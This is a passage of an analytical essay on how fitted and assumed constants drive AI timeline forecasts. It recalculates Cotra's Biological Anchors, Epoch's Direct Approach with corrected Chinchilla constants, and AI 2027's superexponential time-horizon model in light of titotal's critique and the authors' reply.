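Within the range of the data, the three curves differ from the best fit by at most 0.013 nats. Their loss forecasts at 10^23 operations are also close, but their forecasts of the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.0 vary by a factor of about 25, so the entry reports both forecasts.

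If the team published only separate intervals, a reader might vary E while holding K and α fixed. The forecast at 10^23 operations would then range from 1.97 to 2.17, about three times as wide as it should be. Reporting the constants jointly can therefore narrow a forecast as well as reveal hidden uncertainty. The simplest way to do this is to publish a file with the constants from every bootstrap refit, which for 1,500 refits of a five-constant law is only 7,500 numbers.

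The interval shows how uncertain α is, while the printed digits let others reproduce the team's predictions. Writing α as 0.1600 therefore does not mean that the data determine it to four decimal places.

An assumed constant needs a slightly different entry. If the team had set E to 1.80 by judgement, E would have no bootstrap interval, and any interval for α would be too narrow. The entry should then explain why the team chose 1.80 and give the forecasts under other plausible values of E. If 1.80 is a placeholder, the entry should also name the evidence needed to replace it, such as runs with ten times the compute.

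### Length, cost and secrecy

Eight items for each of five constants would take up several pages, but constants from the same fit share most of the entry, so one table per fit is usually enough. The main text could give a short version, such as "E = 1.80, fitted, 90% interval 1.70 to 1.90, extrapolated 100-fold". Kapoor and colleagues let researchers put details in an appendix and leave out an item if they justify the omission. The last item in the entry is a good guide to how much detail a constant needs. If a plausible change in the constant barely changes the result, one line is enough.

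The calculations refit an equation, which takes far less compute than training the models. Training every model again with a second seed doubles the training cost, which many teams can't afford. Without any more training, they can still report that each model had one seed, so readers know the interval leaves out variation between seeds.

Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. The form that Kricheli and colleagues completed for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, contains one compromise. NeurIPS does not require code, but for closed models it expects other researchers to have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". For example, a company could give outside evaluators access to the runs under a confidentiality agreement.

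A company could also publish its constants in relative units. If the invented team measured compute as a multiple of the compute used in its largest run, K would become 0.563, while E, α and the forecasts would stay the same. Others could then check the arithmetic and the uncertainty without learning how much compute the company used, though they could not check how it counted that compute.

Competitors may be able to infer how efficient a company's training is even from relative constants. A company that won't publish them can still register a forecast before a large run and report the error afterwards, as Marin does. But outsiders would then have no constants for their own forecasts.

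## Compute-based AI timelines recalculated with corrected constants

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when developers would be able to afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The median date was about 2050. Cotra warned that she had hardly researched one of the constants it depends on, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed. Later estimates of that rate are much higher, and using them makes the median date more than a decade earlier.

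### From effective compute to a date

Biological Anchors, as the report is usually known, compares the compute needed to train transformative AI using 2020 methods to the effective compute a developer can afford in a given year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, so a method that halves the compute needed for the same performance doubles it. The forecast date is the year in which affordable effective compute reaches the requirement.

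Since nobody had trained such a system, Cotra estimated the requirement from biology. For the three anchors that carry most of the weight, the formula is

training compute = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience. Cotra centred it on 10^16 operations, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K·P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, according to a scaling law fitted to existing models. H, the horizon length, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible for H, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

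The table gives the anchors and their weights as Epoch AI summarised them.

| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation in one human childhood and youth | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-like network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-like network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-like network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
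| Computation over the whole of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None (all of the above are too low) | not given | 10% |

Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations, roughly twelve orders of magnitude below the middle of this range.

Cotra then projected what developers could afford from 2025 onwards. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest training run would double every 2 years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP, and that algorithms would double in efficiency every 2 to 3 years. With 2.5 years for algorithms, yearly growth in effective compute is

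2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32 ≈ 2.46.

At 2.46× growth per year, twelve orders of magnitude take 12 / log₁₀(2.46) ≈ 31 years. Counting from 2020 gives 2051, one year before the full model's median of 2052. The close match is partly coincidence, because growth in the full model is faster before 2025 and slower once spending reaches its limit.

### A rate borrowed from image classifiers

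Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The 2019 model needed about 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet. The compute needed had therefore halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

She then slowed this rate by judgement. She argued that researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and motor control. Her final halving times of 2 to 3.5 years correspond to gains of 22% to 41% a year, or roughly 30%. She did not publish a formula for the adjustment. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, estimated that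 the adjustment lengthened the halving times by a factor of about 1.7.

Cotra flagged the weakness. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, adding that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment. When she shared the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she also described the quantitative estimates in general as "very much in flux".

### What the later rates do to the date

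Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reviewed the forecast using a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 with data from Epoch AI. In that comparison, algorithmic efficiency had grown by about 200% a year (a factor of 3.0) instead of the 30% assumed in the forecast. According to Alexander, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of her model in 2023, had both expected 3.6-fold growth. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher.

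The figure of 3.6 for the old forecasts is probably a slip. The same article gives 3.6 as Epoch's estimate for physical compute alone, and multiplying that by 3.0 for algorithms gives Epoch's total of about 10.7. Cotra's inputs imply growth of 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold a year, and the default settings of Davidson's model imply about 2.5-fold. The correction is therefore nearly 20 years instead of the 10 that the review suggests.

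The next table changes one rate at a time.

| Rates used | Physical compute, yearly factor | Algorithms, yearly factor | Effective compute, yearly factor | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's inputs | 1.87 | 1.32 | 2.46 | 31 |
| Image-classifier rate without her adjustment | 1.87 | 1.68 | 3.14 | 24 |
| Later estimate for algorithms only | 1.87 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 16 |
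| Later estimate for physical compute only | 3.6 | 1.32 | 4.75 | 18 |
| Both later estimates | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 12 |

Cotra's adjustment accounts for about 7 of the 15 years that the algorithmic rate adds. The other 8 come from the image-classifier rate, which could be accurate for image classifiers and still be wrong for frontier AI. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

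Alexander says that Cotra was close on hardware prices and spending, and attributes most of her error to algorithms, but in this calculation physical compute matters almost as much. The difference in physical compute is not entirely Cotra's mistake, because her growth rates apply from 2025, after a rapid build-up she expected, while the later estimates mostly describe growth before 2025.

The table also omits the limits Cotra placed on spending and on total algorithmic gains. If algorithms improved threefold a year for 16 years, they would supply 7.6 of the twelve orders of magnitude, so her limit on those gains could delay the corrected date.

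Crox also put the newer data into Davidson's model, which moved its date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from another assumed constant, the training requirement, which Crox lowered from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations after judging that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

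### Is threefold growth the right correction?

The replacement value is very uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and its 95% interval with updated data is 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviews newer estimates, most of them higher, and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. If physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude would take 14 years at the 2-fold rate and 5 years at the 50-fold rate.

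*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that agree on a halving time of six to eight months, or growth of 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year. One of the three is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives the highest recent figure. It compares models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the article objects that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely account for the result. According to the commenter, their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model to match them looked like a large advance. The high rate may still describe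 how fast followers catch up, but a forecast of new capabilities needs the rate at the frontier.

There is also evidence that algorithmic progress depends on the amount of compute used, rather than being a separate constant. Ho describes experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from the move to transformers and the Chinchilla balance between model size and data. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the last five orders of magnitude are extrapolation.

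If gains grow with scale this way, part of the measured algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs and would slow if compute growth slowed. Biological Anchors multiplies the two growth rates as if they were independent. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the remaining progress, which would again make a rate from image classifiers a poor guide.

### Why the warning did not prevent the error

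Cotra put most of her effort into estimating the compute requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* noted early on that her distribution for it spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude and that she had spent relatively little time on prices, algorithms and spending. For a given anchor, her model used a single growth rate for each of these three. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later argued that this made the model overconfident.

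At Cotra's growth rate, a tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by only 2.6 years. Raising the algorithmic factor from 1.32 to 3.0 moves it about 15 years earlier, as much as cutting the requirement by a factor of 500,000. The warning made clear that the algorithmic rate was weakly supported, but not how many years of the forecast depended on it.

Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive version. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% in the conservative version, 45% in the aggressive one and 18% in her best guess. Such scenarios are useful for showing that the answer is uncertain, but they change several inputs together, so a reader can't see which constant causes the difference.

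A distribution for the algorithmic rate would have helped only if it had been wide enough to include the later value of threefold annual growth. The studies Cotra cited had halving times between 13 and 36 months. With her physical growth rates, that range gives 22 to 32 years for twelve orders of magnitude. Threefold annual growth means a halving time of less than eight months, well outside the range. A formal sensitivity analysis based on those studies would have shown that the constant was important, but it would not have covered the later value. Cotra would have had to widen the range to allow for the possibility that frontier AI progresses much faster than image classification.

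Hadshar's recalculation tested its sensitivity to algorithmic progress over too narrow a range. It replaced some of Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The median forecasts of the superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. Changing their halving time for algorithms from 1.6 to 2.7 years made no significant difference, but Epoch had already published an estimate of 0.75 years in December 2022.

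### Was the error really in one constant?

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure may have largely settled the answer in advance, without any deliberate deception. If Cotra had started with the right algorithmic rate, she might have adjusted other constants until the date sounded reasonable again.

Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed and her other inputs were roughly right. Even without the downward adjustment, the date would have been far too late. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040, included about five changes that shortened the timeline, none of them a simple increase in the algorithmic rate. Reasonable versions of the model could therefore have given earlier dates. The commenter conceded that the update came before ChatGPT, when opinion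 had not yet shifted much, and that the hypothesis is hard to falsify.

The published studies limited the measured rate, as Alexander says, but not the size of the adjustment, which shifted the date by about 7 years. Nobody can tell from the report whether the expected answer influenced that choice. If a forecaster records the inputs, with reasons, before calculating the date, readers can at least rule out adjustments made in response to the result.

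Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had rejected the whole method, including the biological anchors. Alexander defends it by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the estimate, though he grants that this may be luck. The corrected date of around 2030 agrees with many forecasts made in 2026, but this does not settle the dispute, because those forecasts are opinions and anyone who stops correcting a model once its date looks right will always find such agreement.

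### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, replaces the biological anchors with a scaling law. It estimates how much compute a language model needs to produce scientific writing that people can't tell from an expert's. Epoch AI presents the resulting dates as the output of an extrapolation, not as its overall view.

Suppose an ideal judge has to decide whether a text came from an expert or a model. If the loss floor E equals the true entropy of expert text, each token of such text gives the judge on average L − E nats of evidence that the model did not write it. Starting from even odds, 90% certainty takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats, or about 2.2/(L − E) tokens. Human judges need φ times as many. If the model counts as transformative once they need ψ tokens, its loss must satisfy

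L − E = 2.2·φ/ψ.

The standard scaling equation then gives the combination of parameters and data that reaches this loss with the least compute. From there the method projects spending, hardware and algorithms, as Biological Anchors does. Its inputs come from very different sources.

| Input | Value | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, α and β | 2022 Chinchilla constants | Fitted |
| Their standard deviations | 25 for A and B, 0.05 for α and β | Assumed |
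| Text length ψ | 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (80% interval) | Assumed, from an internal poll |
| Human slowdown φ | Median 53 | Assumed, from an internal poll |
| Algorithmic progress in image models | 0.4 orders of magnitude a year | Fitted |
| Adjustment from image models to transformative AI | Median factor of about 0.66 | Assumed, from an internal poll |
| Growth in spending | Based on past training runs | Fitted to past data, then extrapolated |
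| Largest share of world output spent on one run | 0.014% to 1.46% (80% interval) | Assumed |
| Reduction because the method gives an upper limit | 5/7 of the distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude | Assumed |

The sixth row repeats Cotra's step of slowing an image-model rate by judgement, but uses a distribution for the adjustment. Its 80% interval, roughly 0.36 to 1.24, at least allows for faster progress than in image models. The last row reduces a requirement of 10^32 operations a hundredfold, to 10^30.

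The standard deviations also matter more than they seem to. Epoch describes a separate normal distribution for each scaling constant and mentions no correlation between them, but in a real fit a higher β comes with a higher B. With the central values of φ and ψ and the other constants fixed, varying β by one standard deviation either side of 0.28 gives requirements from about 4 × 10^31 to 2 × 10^38 operations, before the 5/7 reduction. Many of the combinations in that range would not fit the Chinchilla runs.

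### How the corrected Chinchilla constants move the dates

Epoch's version used the 2022 Chinchilla constants, which came from an optimizer that had stopped too early. A simplified calculation shows the effect of correcting them. It sets φ to 53 and ψ to about 21,000 tokens, the centres of Epoch's distributions, and the resulting target loss is 0.0055 nats above the floor. The table gives the model that reaches this loss with the least compute, before allowing for better algorithms or the 5/7 reduction.

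| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, as printed | 2.1 × 10^15 | 2.1 × 10^18 | 2.7 × 10^34 |
| 2024, 240 runs | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 8.2 × 10^31 |
| 2024, all 245 runs | 9.6 × 10^14 | 7.3 × 10^14 | 4.2 × 10^30 |

The correction lowers the requirement by a factor of about 300, mostly through the larger data exponent. Adding back the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded lowers it by another factor of 20. All three rows are extreme extrapolations. The second requires about 25,000 times as many tokens as the longest run in the Chinchilla data. The standard error of its fitted floor, 0.03 nats, is more than five times the gap between the target loss and the floor. The floor does not appear in the formula for the target, but an error in it would have distorted the fitted exponents.

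Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) put the corrected constants into Epoch's published code. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044, and the median requirement fell from about 10^36 to 10^34 operations. The probability of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%, and by 2050 from 43% to 62%. With the five excluded runs, the dates were earlier still. Convergence Analysis warns that this code differs from Epoch's interactive model, so the new dates are not an updated forecast. The ten-year shift is more useful than the dates themselves because both runs used the same code.

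Inputs set by judgement can move the dates even further. In the interactive model, Convergence Analysis raised the range for ψ tenfold, as if the AI had to sustain the imitation over ten papers instead of one, and the median moved from 2033 to 2057. The effect is so large because, on the 2022 constants, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.154), where C is training compute. A target ten times closer to the floor therefore takes 10^6.5 times the compute, or 10^5.6 times with the corrected constants. Assuming that human judges are only 2 to 5 times slower than an ideal one moved the median to 2076.

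Growth forecasts also affect the timelines. When Hadshar put inputs from the 2022 tournament into an earlier version of the Direct Approach, its median moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts'. Slower spending growth was again the largest cause.

Epoch's own median has moved from 2036 in that early version to 2029. Its change log lists new rates for spending and algorithms and a revised treatment of the compute requirement, but no correction of the Chinchilla constants. The log and the code are public, so readers can check such changes, but some of the printed inputs are unclear. The page gives A as 306, while the Chinchilla value is 406. If 306 is not just a misprint, it would cut the simplified requirement by more than half. The text also gives growth in spending as 146% to 246% a year, although the historical range it cites is 26% to 151%.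 Those numbers may be yearly multiples of 1.46 to 2.46, which would mean growth of 46% to 146%.

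## Sensitivity analysis of time-horizon forecasts

Time-horizon forecasts extrapolate growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete to estimate when that length will reach a chosen level. This avoids estimating how much compute transformative AI requires, but forecasters have to assume what level is enough and whether growth will speed up. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025, assumed in part of its model that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. That 10% was entered without a range, although changing it can move the forecast by years.

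### METR's trend and its doubling time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length at which an AI is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR tests each model on over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to the results:

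success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human completion time, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a k of about 0.8 and a 90% horizon of about 9 minutes.

In a second fit, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and draws a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. Following METR's January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024, a doubling every 7.6 months.

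The doubling time is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human finished, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error of that size applied equally to every horizon, the doubling time would stay the same, but the forecast date would shift by about 5 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

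Estimates for individual models are much less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do so many of METR's tasks that few remained to set an upper limit on its horizon. Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In the January update, METR had measured how long humans took for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

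Suppose the target is a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours, that takes 3.8 doublings, which is 15 months if the doubling time is 4 months and 27 months if it is 7 months. With a 4-month doubling time, starting from the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives 20 months, and starting from the upper end gives 5 months.

Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI 2027's forecast started at 15 minutes,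 inside the flat region, where a small gain in ability can produce a large jump in the horizon.

### Why AI 2027's horizon becomes infinite

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding of the best engineer at a leading AI company, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend at the 80% success rate. The project's main forecasters disagreed about the horizon such a coder would need, with Eli Lifland choosing 10 years and Nikola Jurkovic 1.5 months.

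The method gave a weight of 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Let T0 be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each later one shrinks. The doublings then take T0, T0(1 − α), T0(1 − α)² and so on. The first n of them take

T0·(1 − (1 − α)^n) / α.

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches T0/α but never exceeds it. With T0 = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

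| Doublings | Months elapsed | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 4.5 | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 18.4 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours (about 1.5 working months) |
| 20 | 39.5 | about 130 working years |
| 30 | 43.1 | about 134,000 working years |
| No limit | 45 | infinite |

The starting horizon does not appear in T0/α. If it were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes and one more month to reach infinity. A Reddit user ran the published simulation with that starting value, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

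The next table changes only α and gives the number of months until the curve reaches each forecaster's threshold.

| Reduction per doubling, α | 1.5 working months | 10 working years | Infinite horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 8% | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The constant matters more for the higher threshold because it affects every doubling, and reaching that threshold takes more doublings. Both tables leave out AI 2027's further assumption that AI would speed up AI research, so the full model would give earlier dates.

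### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which derived the infinite horizon from the published description and code. The model drew T0 from a distribution with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, but fixed α at exactly 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes in every simulation. The write-up contained no justification for the choice of 10%.

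titotal also found little support for this kind of curve. One of the project's arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. If so, titotal replied, part of the apparent recent acceleration comes from earlier release, and the true trend is slower. The project also argued that going from one-week to one-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this, because short tasks have far more tutorials and examples for an AI to learn from.

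According to the caption of the best-known graph from AI 2027, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. By the formula above, using 15% shortens the time until the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 30. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the model had not produced the curve, which he had meant only as a rough illustration. Readers nevertheless used it to judge the forecast. In the thread started by tdo, for example, a commenter compared GPT-5's 25 minutes with the 4 hours that the graph showed for the end of 2025, and took the gap as strong evidence against the model.

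titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. One was AI 2027's superexponential with freely fitted constants, which came out at T0 = 4.6 months and α = 8.4%. In the other, the logarithm of the horizon was a quadratic function of time. Both have three constants, and titotal found a negligible difference in how well they fit. By 2030, however, the superexponential gives an infinite horizon and the quadratic a horizon of a few months. The data could not determine whether the curve has an infinite point at all, much less when.

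titotal went on to draw six curves, each with a plausible argument for relying on some of the data more than the rest.

| Assumption about growth | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with faster research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
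| Quadratic in the logarithm | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorses none of these curves and does not consider them equally likely. They show how far the forecast depends on the choice of equation.

AI 2027's second method started from scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The forecasters assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, then estimated when AIs would reach 1.5, about the level of the best human. They tried upper limits from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the choice made little difference, but every value in that range is above the target. With a limit of 1.4, titotal points out, AIs would never reach it. As in Hadshar's test of algorithmic progress, the constant looked unimportant because the range left out values that would have changed the result. However, each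 forecaster entered their own date into the simulation rather than using the fitted date directly.

### What the authors conceded and changed

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding errors. Its long reply from late 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, accepts several of the criticisms.

The most consequential problem was a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. The model assumed that AI already made progress 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the amounts above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1 back, for a factor of 1.87. The bug also made past AI tools appear to have slowed research down, which is how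 titotal noticed it. Fixing it pushed the median date back by 9 months.

With Lifland's inputs, the simpler method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the corrections, a few smaller improvements, and fixes for problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The project also agreed that its argument about release dates was wrong and that it had underdeveloped its other reasons for expecting superexponential growth. It apologised for the graph, in which it had since found another bug. The code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon, so the curve matched neither its caption nor the model. The project notes that the curve also rose faster in 2025 than the model's central path. The commenter who tested the curve against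 GPT-5 was therefore testing a more aggressive forecast than the model's.

The project added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and involves great uncertainty. It also clarified on its website that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year, while their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland had already given α a range in an update that titotal considered an improvement.

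The project did not give up the superexponential curve. It now thinks that 45% was too little weight, for two reasons:

- **Infinite horizons.** An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, since METR defines length by human time. To get there with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.
- **Transferable skills.** Very long tasks depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another better than the specialised knowledge that short tasks need, so later doublings should come more easily.

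The first argument gives a reason to expect acceleration eventually, if such an AI is possible, but doesn't establish when it would start or how strong it would be. The project grants that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, though it considers this less likely. According to the original write-up of AI 2027's model, the horizon stays finite as long as an AI's success rate keeps falling with task length. But the project now thinks it more likely that success would level off above 80%, or even rise with task length, and either would make the 80% horizon infinite.

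The value of α is based mostly on intuition. Lifland first estimated how hard various increases in horizon would be, then calculated the α those estimates implied. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks gave about 7%, while comparing the step from 1 to 4 weeks with the step from 1 to 4 years gave about 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months and 15 months respectively. He concluded that the equation was probably too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept it because he found no better equation that was similarly simple, and chose a median α of 8% for the next model.

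The project also answered the objection about the 15-nanosecond start. It ties the doubling time to the AI's ability, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. The curve then shifts to the right and would take about 160 years to climb from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes. This removes the absurdity but makes the forecast more sensitive to errors in the starting horizon. If the true horizon was 7.5 minutes and the curve reaches a 4.5-month doubling time at 15 minutes, the whole forecast moves back by 5 months. With T0 held fixed, as in the original model, the same error would delay the 10-year threshold by less than a month. The project's claim that uncertainty about the starting horizon would have little effect is true of the original calculation but less so of the shifted curve.

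### Should forecasters publish judgement-based models?

titotal's broader objection is that people should not make important decisions using a model with neither a strong theory nor a good match to past data. Putting precise dates on such a forecast creates overconfidence, on this view, and it is better to choose plans that work under very different futures. titotal offers no alternative forecast for the same reason.

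The project replies that nobody can avoid judgement, because people already make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, must weigh a large cost now against a benefit spread over decades, and ignoring AI amounts to assuming that it is far off. Since people must use judgement with or without a model, the project argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It compares its work to military wargames, which leave planners better prepared even though they cannot predict a war. It also argues that advice to plan for "extreme uncertainty" is hard to follow without numbers, because spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years would lead to very different plans from giving some weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies.

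The corrections are good evidence for publishing a forecast's code and constants. Because these were public, titotal could find the bug and the project could quantify its effect. An unstated intuition that AI would arrive in 2027 might have contained the same mistake, and nobody could have corrected it.

But this supports publishing the constants more than it supports the way AI 2027 presented them. By the project's own count, almost a million people visited the website within weeks, long before a correction moved one of its medians by more than two years. Most of them probably saw the graph but not the code. A model built on judgement can be useful even when its headline gives a false impression of precision. Labelling the 10% as assumed and showing the dates for 5% and 15% would have fixed much of the problem with almost no extra work. The project fairly remarks that errors of this size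 are normal in the field. The forecast from Davidson's compute-based model, which inspired parts of AI 2027, moved by about ten years when its inputs were corrected, and the Biological Anchors forecast moved by more. This history is also a reason to expect further large corrections and to widen the published range in advance.

### The same constant in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the project released a successor, the AI Futures Model. It measures progress in effective compute instead of months and replaces α with a "doubling difficulty growth factor", d = 1 − α. Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. Growth is superexponential if d is below 1, exponential if d equals 1, and subexponential if d is above 1.

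This constant still dominates the result. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing the constant could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified calculation shows how d can have such a large effect. Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes about sixteen doublings of the time horizon. With d at 0.8, all sixteen together require 4.9 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as the first. The multiple is 9.2 with d at 0.92, the project's median, 16 with d at 1, and 36 with d at 1.1. Slower growth in compute delays the later forecast dates further. At 2.6-fold growth a year, which Kwa assumes until 2029, physical compute rises by an order of magnitude in 2.4 years. At 1.25-fold growth, which he assumes for the 2050s, the same rise takes more than ten years.

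METR's data cannot distinguish an infinite horizon from a finite one, so they cannot narrow the range of d much either. A forecast from this model is incomplete unless it is reported with the value of d used and the dates that other values would give.

### A simpler model and its sensitivity

Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this constant. His own model, from February 2026, leaves it out and has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. It forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, with two equations:

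- growth of S = (L/(1 − f))^a · C^c · S^(1−b)
- f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C·S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and C·S is effective compute. In the first equation, people work only on tasks that AI cannot do, so each remaining task gets more labour as f rises. The constant b makes further software gains harder. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation proceeds from there.

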